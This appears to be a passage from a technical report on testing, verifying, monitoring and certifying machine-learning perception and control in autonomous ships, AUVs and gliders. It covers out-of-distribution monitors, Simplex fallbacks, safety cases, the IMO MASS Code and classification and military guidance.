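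Dong and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with applying the method more widely:

- **The operational profile.** It is hard to estimate from a small number of complex images. Developers also often collect equal numbers of each object for training, so their data don't reflect how often the objects occur in use.
- **Correct labels.** The model's own majority vote is a poor guide in regions where the model performs badly.
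- **Changes within a cell.** The method assumes that all inputs in a cell are equally likely, but real changes in light or water may follow a different pattern.
- **Rare errors.** Finding them takes many trials, and testers can examine only a small sample of the possible regions.
- **Independence.** The calculation treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which the researchers say is hard to justify.

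The AUV study also estimated only whether the detector would name an object correctly, not whether it would locate the object accurately, recognise it in time or keep track of it. The simulator made the task easier because the researchers controlled how often each condition occurred. An operator entering an unfamiliar estuary would have to guess those frequencies, so the method is probably most useful for a vessel that has already worked in an area long enough to record its conditions.

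### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. The verifier receives a network *f*, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that

for every *x* in the input set, *f*(*x*) satisfies the condition.

If the proof succeeds, the condition has no exceptions within the set, however rare. If the condition is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input that breaks it.

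A simple verifier can fail to prove a true claim about even a tiny network. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, and two hidden units that both copy *x*. Its output is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.15, so the output is always 0.15. To check that the output is positive whenever *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the verifier calculates each unit's range but does not account for the two units always being equal. It therefore calculates that the output could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.35, and the proof fails. If it checks 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 separately, the calculated range for each half is 0.05 to 0.25, and the proof succeeds.

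Splitting each of 20 inputs in two produces about a million cases, and an image has far more than 20 inputs. Modern verifiers track some of the relationships between units and split only where it helps, but the computation needed can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Small controllers are more promising. The litter-collecting catamaran's controller had only eight inputs and 128 hidden units. A developer might be able to prove, for instance, that it never commands a hard turn to port when the target is well to starboard and the boat is stationary. But the proof would cover only the network's commands, so it would not have exposed the delay in the control board that made the catamaran overshoot its turns.

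Perception models have a more basic problem, because no one can write down the set of all images that contain a kayak. Developers can only certify how a model handles small changes to each labelled image, and a thousand such certificates for clear images would not cover foggy ones. A proof also cannot correct a bad specification. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof about any software applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

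### Searching for counterexamples in sonar images

Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, studied a detector that finds harbour walls in side-scan sonar images. They concluded that proving properties of a detector this large was infeasible in most cases with limited computing resources, so they specified the properties they wanted to prove and searched for counterexamples.

The first property concerned general noise. Every pixel could become brighter or darker by up to a fixed percentage, and the detector still had to report the wall in the right class and with enough confidence. The second concerned the dark lines that appear when waves lift the sonar out of the water. The researchers selected rows of the image at random and let their pixels darken, leaving the rest unchanged.

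For each wall the detector had found, the software searched for up to two minutes for a harmful change. If it found one, it tried a smaller limit on the changes; otherwise it tried a larger one. For general noise, it started with a range of 0% to 8% and halved it up to five times, which narrowed the limit to within 0.25 percentage points. The researchers then retrained the detector on the counterexamples, which produced the small gain in robustness reported earlier.

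A counterexample is conclusive because anyone can run the altered image through the detector and see it fail, but an unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence. The two-minute limit was a practical choice, and a longer search or a better method might have found a failure. The search also started from walls that the detector had already found, so it could not measure how often the detector missed a wall in the original image. For an AUV in a harbour, that may be the more dangerous error.

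The method still gives developers specific failures to correct and a way to compare versions of a detector under the same search. It does not give them a failure rate, because the search targets harmful changes regardless of how often they occur.

### Simulated encounters

Simulation seems to remove the shortage of test hours. A developer who runs 100 copies of the software at 100 times normal speed can complete three million test hours in 12.5 days. The developer can also repeat an encounter exactly after changing the software, and can test collisions without damaging any vessels.

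In scenario-based testing, the developer describes a type of encounter and varies its details. If a crossing has ten possible values for each of six quantities (the other ship's speed, course and distance, and the current, wind and visibility), there are a million combinations. Testers can sample them in proportion to how often they occur to estimate the failure rate, or they can search for the combinations most likely to cause a collision, which finds faults faster.

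Testers can combine the two approaches if they know how often each type of encounter occurs. Suppose close crossings in fog make up one in 1,000 encounters. The testers simulate 1,000 of these crossings and record 20 collisions, a rate of 2%. Such crossings then contribute 0.02 × 0.001 to the overall collision rate, or one collision in 50,000 encounters. Random sampling would have needed about 50,000 encounters to produce one such collision. But the one-in-1,000 figure has to come from records of real traffic, and the testers still have to examine the other 999 encounters in every 1,000.

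The result also depends on which parts of the vessel the simulator includes. Many encounters between ships are largely a matter of geometry, which a computer can represent well. But if the simulator gives the planning software a perfect list of nearby vessels, it doesn't test the detector. To test both, it has to generate realistic camera, radar or sonar data, which is slower and much harder. A detector that does well in simulated fog may still do badly at sea because the simulator left out droplets on the lens.

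According to Dong and colleagues, developers should rely on simulation only if they can justify its realism, it covers enough of the relevant scenarios, and they check its results with some real-world tests. The controller trials show why real-world tests matter. One simulator wrongly predicted that an AUV controller would cope with extra weight, and another reproduced the catamaran's steering problem only after researchers had measured the thruster delay on the real boat.

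More simulated hours cannot reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out. Suppose glare from wet decks makes a detector fail once in 5,000 hours at sea, and the simulator has no glare. The software could complete a billion simulated hours without encountering the failure. By the 3/*r* rule, testers would have a 95% chance of encountering the failure at least once in 15,000 hours at sea. Simulation is a good way to find faults and compare versions cheaply, but ruling out hazards that nobody thought to simulate takes time at sea, preferably in the conditions that the simulator represents worst.

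## Can a vessel detect unfamiliar conditions and respond safely?

A vessel can detect some unfamiliar conditions, but no monitor can detect them all. The vessel may also have no safe way to respond to an alarm at sea. Even if a monitor catches 95% of unusual camera frames, about five in six of its alarms can be false because such frames are rare. In a December 2025 study, the best vision-language model chose a manoeuvre that human raters accepted in 68% of harbour scenes, compared with 50% for a rule that always steered to starboard.

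A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a model's inputs or outputs are reliable. The monitor has no correct labels during a voyage, so it has to rely on indirect signs that the model may be wrong.

### Four kinds of monitor

Most monitors calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The easiest score to compute is the classifier's own confidence, which is the highest value from its softmax function. The monitor raises an alarm if this value is below, say, 0.7. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe this score as still highly competitive with more elaborate ones, but that is a low standard. They tested it and similar scores on 14 image classifiers. Monitors with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

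A monitor can instead compare a new image with the training images using features, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute from each image. Developers record the features of the training images, and during operation the monitor measures how far a new image's features are from those of the nearest class. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much the training features vary in each direction. A difference of 2 counts as one unit in a direction where their standard deviation is 2, but as four units where it is 0.5.

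The distance score fails when the network has not learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Given one dog and one familiar image, the score would rank the dog as more unusual only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, because the training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats. A detector trained on ships and buoys could likewise miss an unfamiliar object that shares their features.

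Disagreement between models is another possible signal. Developers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and compare their outputs. Suppose two copies classify a silhouette. If both give 50% for "ship" and 50% for "buoy", they agree that the image is ambiguous. If one gives 100% for "ship" and the other 100% for "buoy", the average is the same but the copies disagree completely. The monitor can separate these cases by calculating

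disagreement = *H*(average output) − average of *H*(each output),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a 50–50 split and 0 for certainty. The disagreement is 0 bits in the first example and 1 bit in the second. However, more training data make the copies more alike, so they disagree less, although the sea still contains things that none of them has trained on. In an experiment with a related method, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as the training data increased.

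Finally, developers can train a separate network, called an autoencoder, to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. A monitor then scores each new image by its reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels. An image with unfamiliar patterns should be harder to rebuild. But a smooth grey picture of fog is easy to rebuild, so it may have a lower error than an ordinary picture of a crowded harbour. Li and colleagues found a related problem in models that estimate how probable an image is. Fitting the familiar images better did not consistently improve detection of unfamiliar ones, and in one experiment detection steadily worsened as the fit improved.

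### Setting a threshold

Christensen and colleagues tested a distance-based monitor on photographs of ship traffic. A vision-language model first describes each photograph in one sentence, mentioning only what matters for navigation. A second model converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The monitor then compares this embedding, *e*, with the embeddings *e*ᵢ of 1,000 ordinary photographs:

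*s*(*e*) = 1 − maxᵢ [*e* · *e*ᵢ / (‖*e*‖ ‖*e*ᵢ‖)].

The expression in square brackets is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A photograph that closely matches an ordinary one therefore scores near 0.

To set the threshold, the researchers scored each of the 1,000 ordinary photographs against the other 999. They chose 0.2375, the value that 95% of these scores did not exceed. The monitor therefore raises an alarm if even the most similar ordinary photograph has a similarity below 0.7625.

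This procedure needs no examples of hazards, which helps because nobody can collect examples of them all. But it controls only the false-alarm rate, which should be about 5% on similar photographs, and does not estimate how many hazards the monitor will miss.

In a small test, the monitor raised false alarms on about 4% of 100 other ordinary photographs. It also caught all ten hazards that the researchers had created by editing photographs, including a burning dock and floating containers. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a monitor that detects only 74% of such hazards would catch all ten one time in 20. The system processed at most one image per second and relied on models in the cloud, so a vessel without a data link could not use it in this form.

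### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a camera records 10,000 frames, of which 100 are out of distribution. A monitor catches 95% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of distribution | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are right. At one frame per second, the 10,000 frames cover less than three hours, with a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%.

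Waiting for three alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and whatever caused one false alarm will often cause the next. If the errors were independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000, while the chance of three consecutive correct ones would still be 86%. Waiting also takes time that the vessel may need to turn.

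Whether to act on such alarms depends on how disruptive the response is. With 495 false alarms and 95 correct ones, responding to all of them is worthwhile only if ignoring a correct alarm would do more than 5.2 times as much harm as responding to a false one. Slowing down briefly might meet that condition, but stopping and calling an operator every 20 seconds probably would not, and the operator would soon stop taking the calls seriously.

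### What no monitor can detect

A better monitor would raise fewer false alarms, but there is a limit to how good any monitor can be. Let *V* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions give to any one set of inputs. The inputs that trigger an alarm are one such set, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *V*.

If *V* is 0.6, for example, a monitor with 5% false alarms can detect at most 65% of unfamiliar inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is generally impossible when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. They often overlap at sea, where the same grey image could come from light mist in the training data or from the edge of a fog bank.

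In a pure concept shift, such as a change in where ships pick up their pilots, *V* is zero, so a monitor that checks only a prediction model's inputs cannot do better than chance. Detecting the shift would require comparing the predictions with where the ships actually went.

Developers also must choose the monitor before they know what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Any monitor that accepts most familiar inputs will miss a new condition whose inputs all fall within the range it accepts. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility theorems, but also find that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. After testing a monitor on fog, ice or glare, a developer can therefore reasonably claim that it detects those conditions, but not that it detects anything unfamiliar.

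Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although no real monitor would have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier still had an error of more than 5% on a difficult set of images.

In tests, training a network to be uncertain about examples of unfamiliar images improved its detection of most new kinds of object, but cut its accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered images. A vessel in mist may be better off with a detector that still recognises familiar objects than with one that reliably warns of unfamiliar conditions.

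### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An operator mainly needs to know when the model is wrong, and unfamiliar inputs are an imperfect guide to that. A detector may correctly identify a large tanker in fog even though it was never trained on foggy images, yet miss a kayak after training on hundreds of them. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would flag the tanker, which the detector got right, but not the kayak it missed.

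In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues used the known labels of standard image collections to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector, then counted how many of a network's errors it caught. In most tests with new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many correct outputs.

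It is also unclear where "unfamiliar" begins. In one example, a network's accuracy fell from 94% on the original images to 80% when researchers doubled the brightness and 38% when they quadrupled it, with no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar brightness. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch. They also suggest fitting the monitor only on training images that the network gets right. For one monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with little change in the share of alarms that were correct.

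Although these experiments used small everyday images, the distinction also applies to marine sensors. However, testing whether a monitor detects wrong outputs requires labelled data from the unfamiliar conditions, and such data are scarce, especially for sonar.

### Estimating sonar performance during a mission

One way round the shortage is to create targets whose positions are known. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, developed a method for minehunting AUVs that estimates how well the detector works on the seabed below:

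1. The software estimates the shape of the seabed from the side-scan image.
2. It places a three-dimensional model of a target at random positions and calculates the echoes and shadows that the target would produce.
3. A neural network adjusts the result to resemble images from the sonar in use.
4. The detector processes the altered image, and the software records which targets it finds.
5. The software repeats this many times and averages the results into a map of the detection rate.

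In one example, the detector found fewer inserted targets among marine growth than on flat seabed, and fewer at long range, where shadows hide more of the seabed. At the end of its mission, the AUV can return to the areas where the detector performed poorly. The researchers built this behaviour into their company's autonomy software and illustrated it with a simulated mission.

Processing an image made from 1,000 sonar pulses takes between half a second and a minute, depending on the setting. At a range of 75 metres, each echo takes a tenth of a second to return. If the sonar waits for each echo, collecting the pulses takes at least 100 seconds, so even the slowest setting would keep up. Fewer repetitions save time but make the map less precise. For example, if the detector finds 14 of 20 targets inserted in one area, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a standard error of about 10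 percentage points.

This method measures detection directly and doesn't depend on whether the seabed resembles the training data. Its main weakness is that the targets are simulated. If real mines are half-buried or overgrown and the inserted ones are clean, the map will overstate how well mines can be detected. The results also depend on the direction of view, so a complete map needs two passes at right angles.

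Guerneve and colleagues also tried sorting the seabed into types that an operator had named in advance. Precision was 85% on six simulated seabeds. These labels are easier for people to interpret, but they identify only the type of seabed, not how often the detector works there.

### Monitoring a glider's movement

Operators can also look for problems in how a vehicle moves. Underwater gliders travel for weeks by changing their buoyancy, and they usually surface every four hours to send data. *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (Yang, Lembke and colleagues, 2023) uses a glider's track and heading to estimate its speed through the water and the current around it. The software raises an alarm if the glider's speed falls outside 0.15 to 0.25 m/s.

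The software was applied to four deployments off Georgia and Florida. In October 2022, the estimated speed of a glider called Franklin left the normal range at about the time its pilot suspected that remoras, fish that cling to larger animals, had attached themselves or that something had caught on a wing. Another glider probably picked up remoras in March 2023. The software detected the problem at about 20:00 on 11 March when given the full recordings, but not until about 03:00 the next day when given only the reduced data transmitted during the mission. A third glider suddenly rolled 47 degrees and came back with a bent wing and what looked like shark tooth marks.

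Strong currents can make a healthy glider seem faulty, so the software is meant to dismiss an alarm when two estimates of the current differ too much. With the published settings, this check can never dismiss an alarm. The formula divides the difference by twice the highest current speed in either set of estimates, so the result cannot exceed the threshold of 1. The two estimates agreed closely in the remora cases, so the flaw does not undermine those detections. However, the researchers chose the deployments because they contained anomalies, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for uneventful missions.

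The University of York's *2.2.4.1 Verification of sensing requirements* describes a 19-day field test of this kind of monitoring, which used a data-driven anomaly detector on a glider off Mallorca in July 2021. Monitoring movement can reveal a problem whatever its cause, but only after the problem has affected the vehicle, so it would not reveal that a sonar detector had missed a mine.

### Vision-language models and safe manoeuvres

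Christensen and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could respond to an alarm by choosing a short manoeuvre that keeps the vessel safe until an operator takes over. Their software marks the water in a camera image and draws up to 15 straight paths across it, discarding any that leave the water or pass too close to an obstacle. The model then chooses one of the numbered paths or tells the boat to hold position. Restricting the model to these options limits the harm a bad choice can do, but the safest move may not be among them because the camera only faces forward.

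The test used 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four hazards. The scenes with a diver's flag or a person in the water were real photographs. The researchers made the fire and warning-sign scenes by editing real photographs with an image generator. At least 11 people rated the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it.

| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the raters' best choices | Delay |
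|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 43% | 6 seconds |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |

The advantage over the simple rules is uncertain. With 40 scenes, the 95% confidence interval for the best model runs from 52% to 80%. It was also the best of 21 combinations of model and setting tested on the same scenes, so its score is somewhat higher than it would be on new ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

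The models had most trouble with small hazards. The weakest quarter of their scene descriptions included 64% of all descriptions of diver's flags and 30% of those of people in the water, but only 1% of those of fires. The models often mistook a flag or a swimmer for a buoy. Sometimes they recommended slowing down without recognising the hazard, so sensible advice is not proof that a model has understood the scene. Even a correct description did not always lead to an acceptable path.

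For the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated the boat's movement at one knot. After a minute, the best model's choices had taken the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping course had taken it 4.3 metres closer. In the worst case, the model's choice brought the boat 0.9 metres closer.

The system also ran five times on a real five-metre boat. Each time it chose a manoeuvre, and an operator on shore then took control and docked the boat safely. A person triggered the alarms, so these runs did not test the monitor. The model took about 30 seconds to respond. In that time, a boat travels 15 metres at one knot and 154 metres at ten knots. A faster vessel would need a simpler response that starts immediately.

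### The Simplex arrangement

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which provides such a response. A complex controller, which may be a learned one, normally steers the vessel, while a simple controller whose behaviour engineers have verified stands by. Decision software switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the vessel to safety.

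The timing of the switch matters most. Suppose a USV approaches an obstacle at speed *v*, and the simple controller can slow it at a rate *a*. If the software checks the distance every Δ*t* seconds and the thrusters take *t*₀ seconds to respond, it must switch at a distance of

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *v*(Δ*t* + *t*₀).

At 5 m/s, with a deceleration of 0.25 m/s², one check per second and a two-second thruster delay, *d* is 50 + 15 = 65 metres. Engineers would add a margin for measurement errors. They would also require a greater distance before returning control to the complex controller, since control might otherwise switch rapidly back and forth.

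Nobody has to verify the complex controller, because the simple one takes over before a bad command can do irreversible harm. This could make a learned steering policy much easier to accept. But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. With a following current of 1 m/s, the USV would need about 88 metres instead of 65, and would still drift towards the obstacle after it had stopped moving through the water.

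Simplex gives less protection against perception failures. If the learned detector misses an obstacle, the decision software has no distance to check and never switches to the backup controller. The software needs a separate source of information, such as radar, although radar can also miss small craft. An AUV near the seabed can use an echo sounder to measure its altitude.

### Safe fallbacks at sea

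The simple controller also needs somewhere safe to take the vessel. A car can often pull over, but no equivalent works everywhere at sea.

| Fallback | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Working thrusters, a reliable position and enough power to resist wind and current | The vessel blocks a channel, or another vessel runs into it |
| Stop the engines | Nothing | In a one-knot current, the vessel drifts about 300 metres in ten minutes |
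| Anchor | Suitable depth and seabed | The anchor damages a cable or pipeline |
| Continue slowly | Reliable sensing ahead | The vessel moves into the hazard |
| Surface (AUV) | Buoyancy and clear water above | The AUV meets a ship, ice or a structure, or reveals its position |
| Stay submerged (AUV) | Enough battery power, or a suitable seabed to rest on | The AUV has no radio or satellite positioning and may be hard to recover |

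Christensen and colleagues note that stopping is not always possible and can increase the risk. The Lake Erie USV, for example, was holding position when a pleasure boat ran over it. In their own system, the boat holds position if the model fails to respond or no path is clear, which is reasonable in a sheltered harbour but could be dangerous in a shipping lane. The draft international code they worked from called for a predefined fallback state, but such a state is not necessarily safe everywhere.

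A fallback must also last until someone can take over. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on automated inland vessels in which operators could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. A survey they cite suggests that crews of merchant ships may need minutes. At ten knots, a vessel covers about 100 metres in 20 seconds and more than 900 metres in three minutes. In another study they cite, operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. Hodge and colleagues describe a process in which developers decide before deployment what the system will do immediately after each alert, how they will assess its effects and how they will correct the cause.

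An AUV may have nobody to take over. Underwater, it can usually communicate only by sound, which carries little data and needs a receiver within range. If a glider that surfaces every four hours develops a fault just after diving, its pilots may not find out for almost four hours. The onboard software has to respond without them, using instructions operators gave it before the dive.

Those instructions should change with the vehicle's surroundings. In open water, an AUV can often drop a weight and float up. Beneath a shipping lane, it might first move 500 metres to one side, which takes less than six minutes at 1.5 m/s. Beneath ice, it may have to return to the hole where it entered. A navy might prefer to leave an AUV on the seabed, and risk losing it, if surfacing would reveal an operation. Most of these choices depend on the vehicle's estimate of its own position, so a vehicle that detects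 a possible navigation fault may be unable to determine which fallback is safe.

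## What must operators show before an autonomous vessel is approved?

Operators generally have to show that the vessel is acceptably safe in stated conditions, but hardly any rules limit how many errors its learned models may make. An international safety code for the autonomous operation of cargo ships has been in effect since 1 July 2026. It is voluntary, excludes warships and leaves the pass mark to the government whose flag the ship flies. Military rules deal more directly with unfamiliar conditions and opponents, but they also set no general pass mark.

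### A safety case for an obstacle detector

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Suppose an operator wants approval for a survey USV that uses a learned camera detector to avoid small craft. With invented figures, the core of the case might be:

- **Claim.** The detector misses fewer than one in 100 small craft on a collision course. A craft counts as missed if the detector has not reported it by the time it is 100 metres away.
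- **Context.** The USV works in one harbour, by day, at up to 5 m/s and with at least two nautical miles of visibility. A separate radar system stops it if an obstacle appears ahead.
- **Evidence.** In harbour trials, the detector reported all 300 small craft in time, according to a record kept by human lookouts.

The limit of one miss in 100 comes from a limit on collisions. Suppose the operator will accept one collision in 1,000 such encounters, and the radar prevents nine in ten of the collisions that the detector's misses would cause. The detector can then miss one craft in 100. By the 3/*r* rule, 300 successes in a row support a miss rate no higher than this with 95% confidence.

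The step most exposed to unfamiliar conditions is the inference from the trials to ordinary service. Suppose none of the trials took place in low sun, which the stated context allows. If the detector misses 20% of craft in low sun and 0.5% otherwise, and low sun accounts for 10% of encounters in service, the true miss rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.45%.

That is more than twice the limit, even though every statement in the evidence is true. The radar figure has a similar weakness, because some craft that the camera misses, such as kayaks, may also return an echo too weak for the radar to detect.

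### The AMLAS method

Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. It has six stages, and developers produce both evidence and an argument at each one:

1. **Scoping.** They define the detector's task and work out how its errors could cause an accident.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn the limit on accidents into requirements for the model, such as the one-in-100 miss rate, and list the conditions in which it must meet them.
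3. **Data management.** They show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Model learning.** They justify the choice of model and training method, and test the result during development.
5. **Verification.** They test the finished model on data that played no part in its development.
6. **Deployment.** They show that the model still meets its requirements on the vessel, and plan how to monitor it.

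The low-sun problem could go undetected through all six stages. If nobody lists low sun as a condition in the second stage, the data can look complete in the third without containing any low-sun examples, and the verification data in the fifth may have the same gap. Independent verification helps most when the people doing it also question the list of conditions.

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, consider AMLAS still immature for the most safety-critical systems. They also argue that it focuses more on failures specific to machine learning, such as those caused by poor data, than on wider errors over a system's life. The three, who work for an engineering firm, propose evidence based instead on the general safety standard IEC 61508 and a 2024 technical report that extends it to AI. The technical report separates AI that engineers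 can assure with existing standards from AI that needs additional methods, as learned perception typically does. Barker and colleagues still expect operators to produce a safety case.

### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety. These are generally ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. The code excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not have covered the Lake Erie USV. It also does not deal with AUVs.

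Chapters 8 to 10 describe what the ship and its software should be able to do:

- **Operational envelope.** This should cover the whole ship's functions, area, traffic and weather limits, and how people and software divide the work.
- **Design domain.** Each autonomous function has its own domain, based on a risk assessment, with limits such as maximum wind speed and wave height. The function should be able to detect whether it is operating within them.
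- **Fallback.** A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a predefined fallback state that avoids harm to people, other ships and the environment. Operators should be able to test the response. If the risk assessment calls for it, the ship should have several independent fallback states, with contingency plans in case it cannot stay within any of them.
- **Human control.** A human master is always responsible for the ship. Crew or remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over.
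- **Robustness and adaptability.** Systems should work effectively in adverse conditions and diverse waters. They should also adapt to changing environments and tasks.
- **Testing.** Developers should use detailed simulation and test components, their integration and the complete system. An annex adds that test plans should consider unexpected inputs, and that simulation should not replace full-scale tests.
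- **Software.** Software should have an explicit design domain, and its decisions should be explainable. Developers should test its robustness throughout its life.

These chapters do not mention machine learning, because IMO wrote the code to apply to any technology. Some provisions are therefore much harder to meet with a learned model than with ordinary software. A function can check a wind limit with a wind gauge, but it must rely on an imperfect runtime monitor to detect images unlike the training data. Developers also usually cannot explain why a neural network with millions of parameters missed a particular buoy.

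The call for adaptability can also conflict with the call for a well-defined domain. A developer can meet both if the system adapts only within limits the developer has already tested. But if "adapt" includes coping with conditions nobody foresaw, the developer cannot have tested every response. Chapters 8 to 10 contain no rule for deciding between the two.

The only number in these chapters is a minimum of 30 days for keeping recorded data. The records should be detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions and should be recoverable by investigators after an accident. Such records would have helped explain several of the marine accidents described earlier.

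### What the code leaves to flag states

A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, decides whether to approve it. The applicant and the flag state agree on the criteria and a plan for assessing the ship against them. The flag state can ask for more documents or accept a different approval process. It can also issue a provisional certificate that limits trials to a particular area and period.

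The basic standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", but it doesn't specify an accident rate. The fallback provisions prohibit "intolerable risk", which the code defines as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. This definition is circular, so the flag state has to decide what risk is tolerable.

Two governments could therefore follow the code and still demand very different evidence. For the harbour detector, one might accept 300 successful encounters, while the other might ask for 3,000 to show a miss rate below one in 1,000. A ship's certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state should issue another only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies. This gives some protection against owners who look for the more lenient government.

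### When the code could become mandatory

IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Published dates differ partly because adoption and entry into force are easy to confuse. Barker and colleagues (2025) gave 2032 as the expected adoption date.

Governments are meant to gain experience with the voluntary code before a mandatory version is developed. IMO scheduled its safety committee to work on a framework for this phase in December 2026, and scheduled development of the mandatory version for 2028. The error rates that governments accept in the meantime could influence the final text, but only if governments publish those rates.

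### Classification societies

Classification societies inspect ships and set technical standards for them. Flag states often authorise these societies to issue certificates, so their guidance can matter even where it is not legally binding. DNV, for example, has a class notation for autonomous ships called AROS, with modes that range from remote control to full autonomy.

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) are much more specific about learned models than the IMO code. Developers should document where their data came from and what the data lack. In one example, most of the images were taken in daylight and small vessels are under-represented in the AIS data. Developers should also test the model under unexpected conditions and set up automatic safeguards for when the system leaves its intended domain.

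A sample evaluation report shows what numerical criteria might look like. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Acceptable score | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between predicted and true boxes | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on adversarial inputs | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

All three averages pass, but all three lowest scores are below the acceptable level. If the lowest score came from fog, the model on a vessel that often worked in fog would perform below the standard for much of its time at sea.

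The out-of-distribution score also depends on which unfamiliar images the developer chooses. For example, Guérin and colleagues tested a network on brightened images, and whether it passed would have depended on how bright they made them. The adversarial test in the sample report has a similar limitation. It uses the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, so a good score is weak evidence that the model would withstand printed patches.

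These figures are only examples. The developer or operator proposes and justifies the criteria. Bureau Veritas can reject criteria for monitoring the model in service if they are too lenient, and it suggests that a maximum error rate of 30% might be too lenient. The sample operating log includes an error rate for one hour at sea, but calculating an error rate requires the correct answers, which a vessel doesn't normally have during a voyage.

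The guidelines do not cover language models, cybersecurity or how to integrate a learned component into a larger system. An operator who followed them for the harbour detector would have to show separately that the detector's reports reached the planner in time to avoid a collision.

### Military rules

The main British document is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It distinguishes between what staff "must" do and what they "should" do, and its requirements apply to suppliers through their contracts.

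When the ministry buys a civilian autonomous system, staff must identify the "military delta", the differences between the conditions the system was designed for and those of military use. They must then test how far its performance drops. For the harbour USV, the delta might include night operations, jammed satellite navigation and boats disguised as fishing vessels. The original 300 encounters would not provide evidence about any of these.

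Ministry of Defence staff must also show that the AI behaves safely when its inputs fall outside the design domain. This goes further than requiring the AI to stay inside the domain, but it can cover only the inputs that someone thinks to test. JSP 936 acknowledges that developers are unlikely to identify every such input, and that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour even within the domain.

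The rules also explicitly require security analysis to cover misleading inputs that cause wrong outputs and tampering with training data. If an opponent could push the system outside its domain, staff must consider whether it should stop safely or keep working. A minehunting AUV that surfaces whenever its sonar detector picks up something strange may be safe in peacetime, but in wartime an opponent could trigger that response to locate the vehicle.

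The IMO code deals with unauthorised access and cyber interference, but not specifically with objects designed to mislead a model, such as a patch on a hull that a camera sees, which involves no intrusion into the ship's systems. IMO has also approved the use of VDES, a successor to AIS that can authenticate messages, which may make false AIS messages harder to send. The new regulations are due to take effect in 2028, but ships will be able to use either system, so false AIS messages will remain possible.

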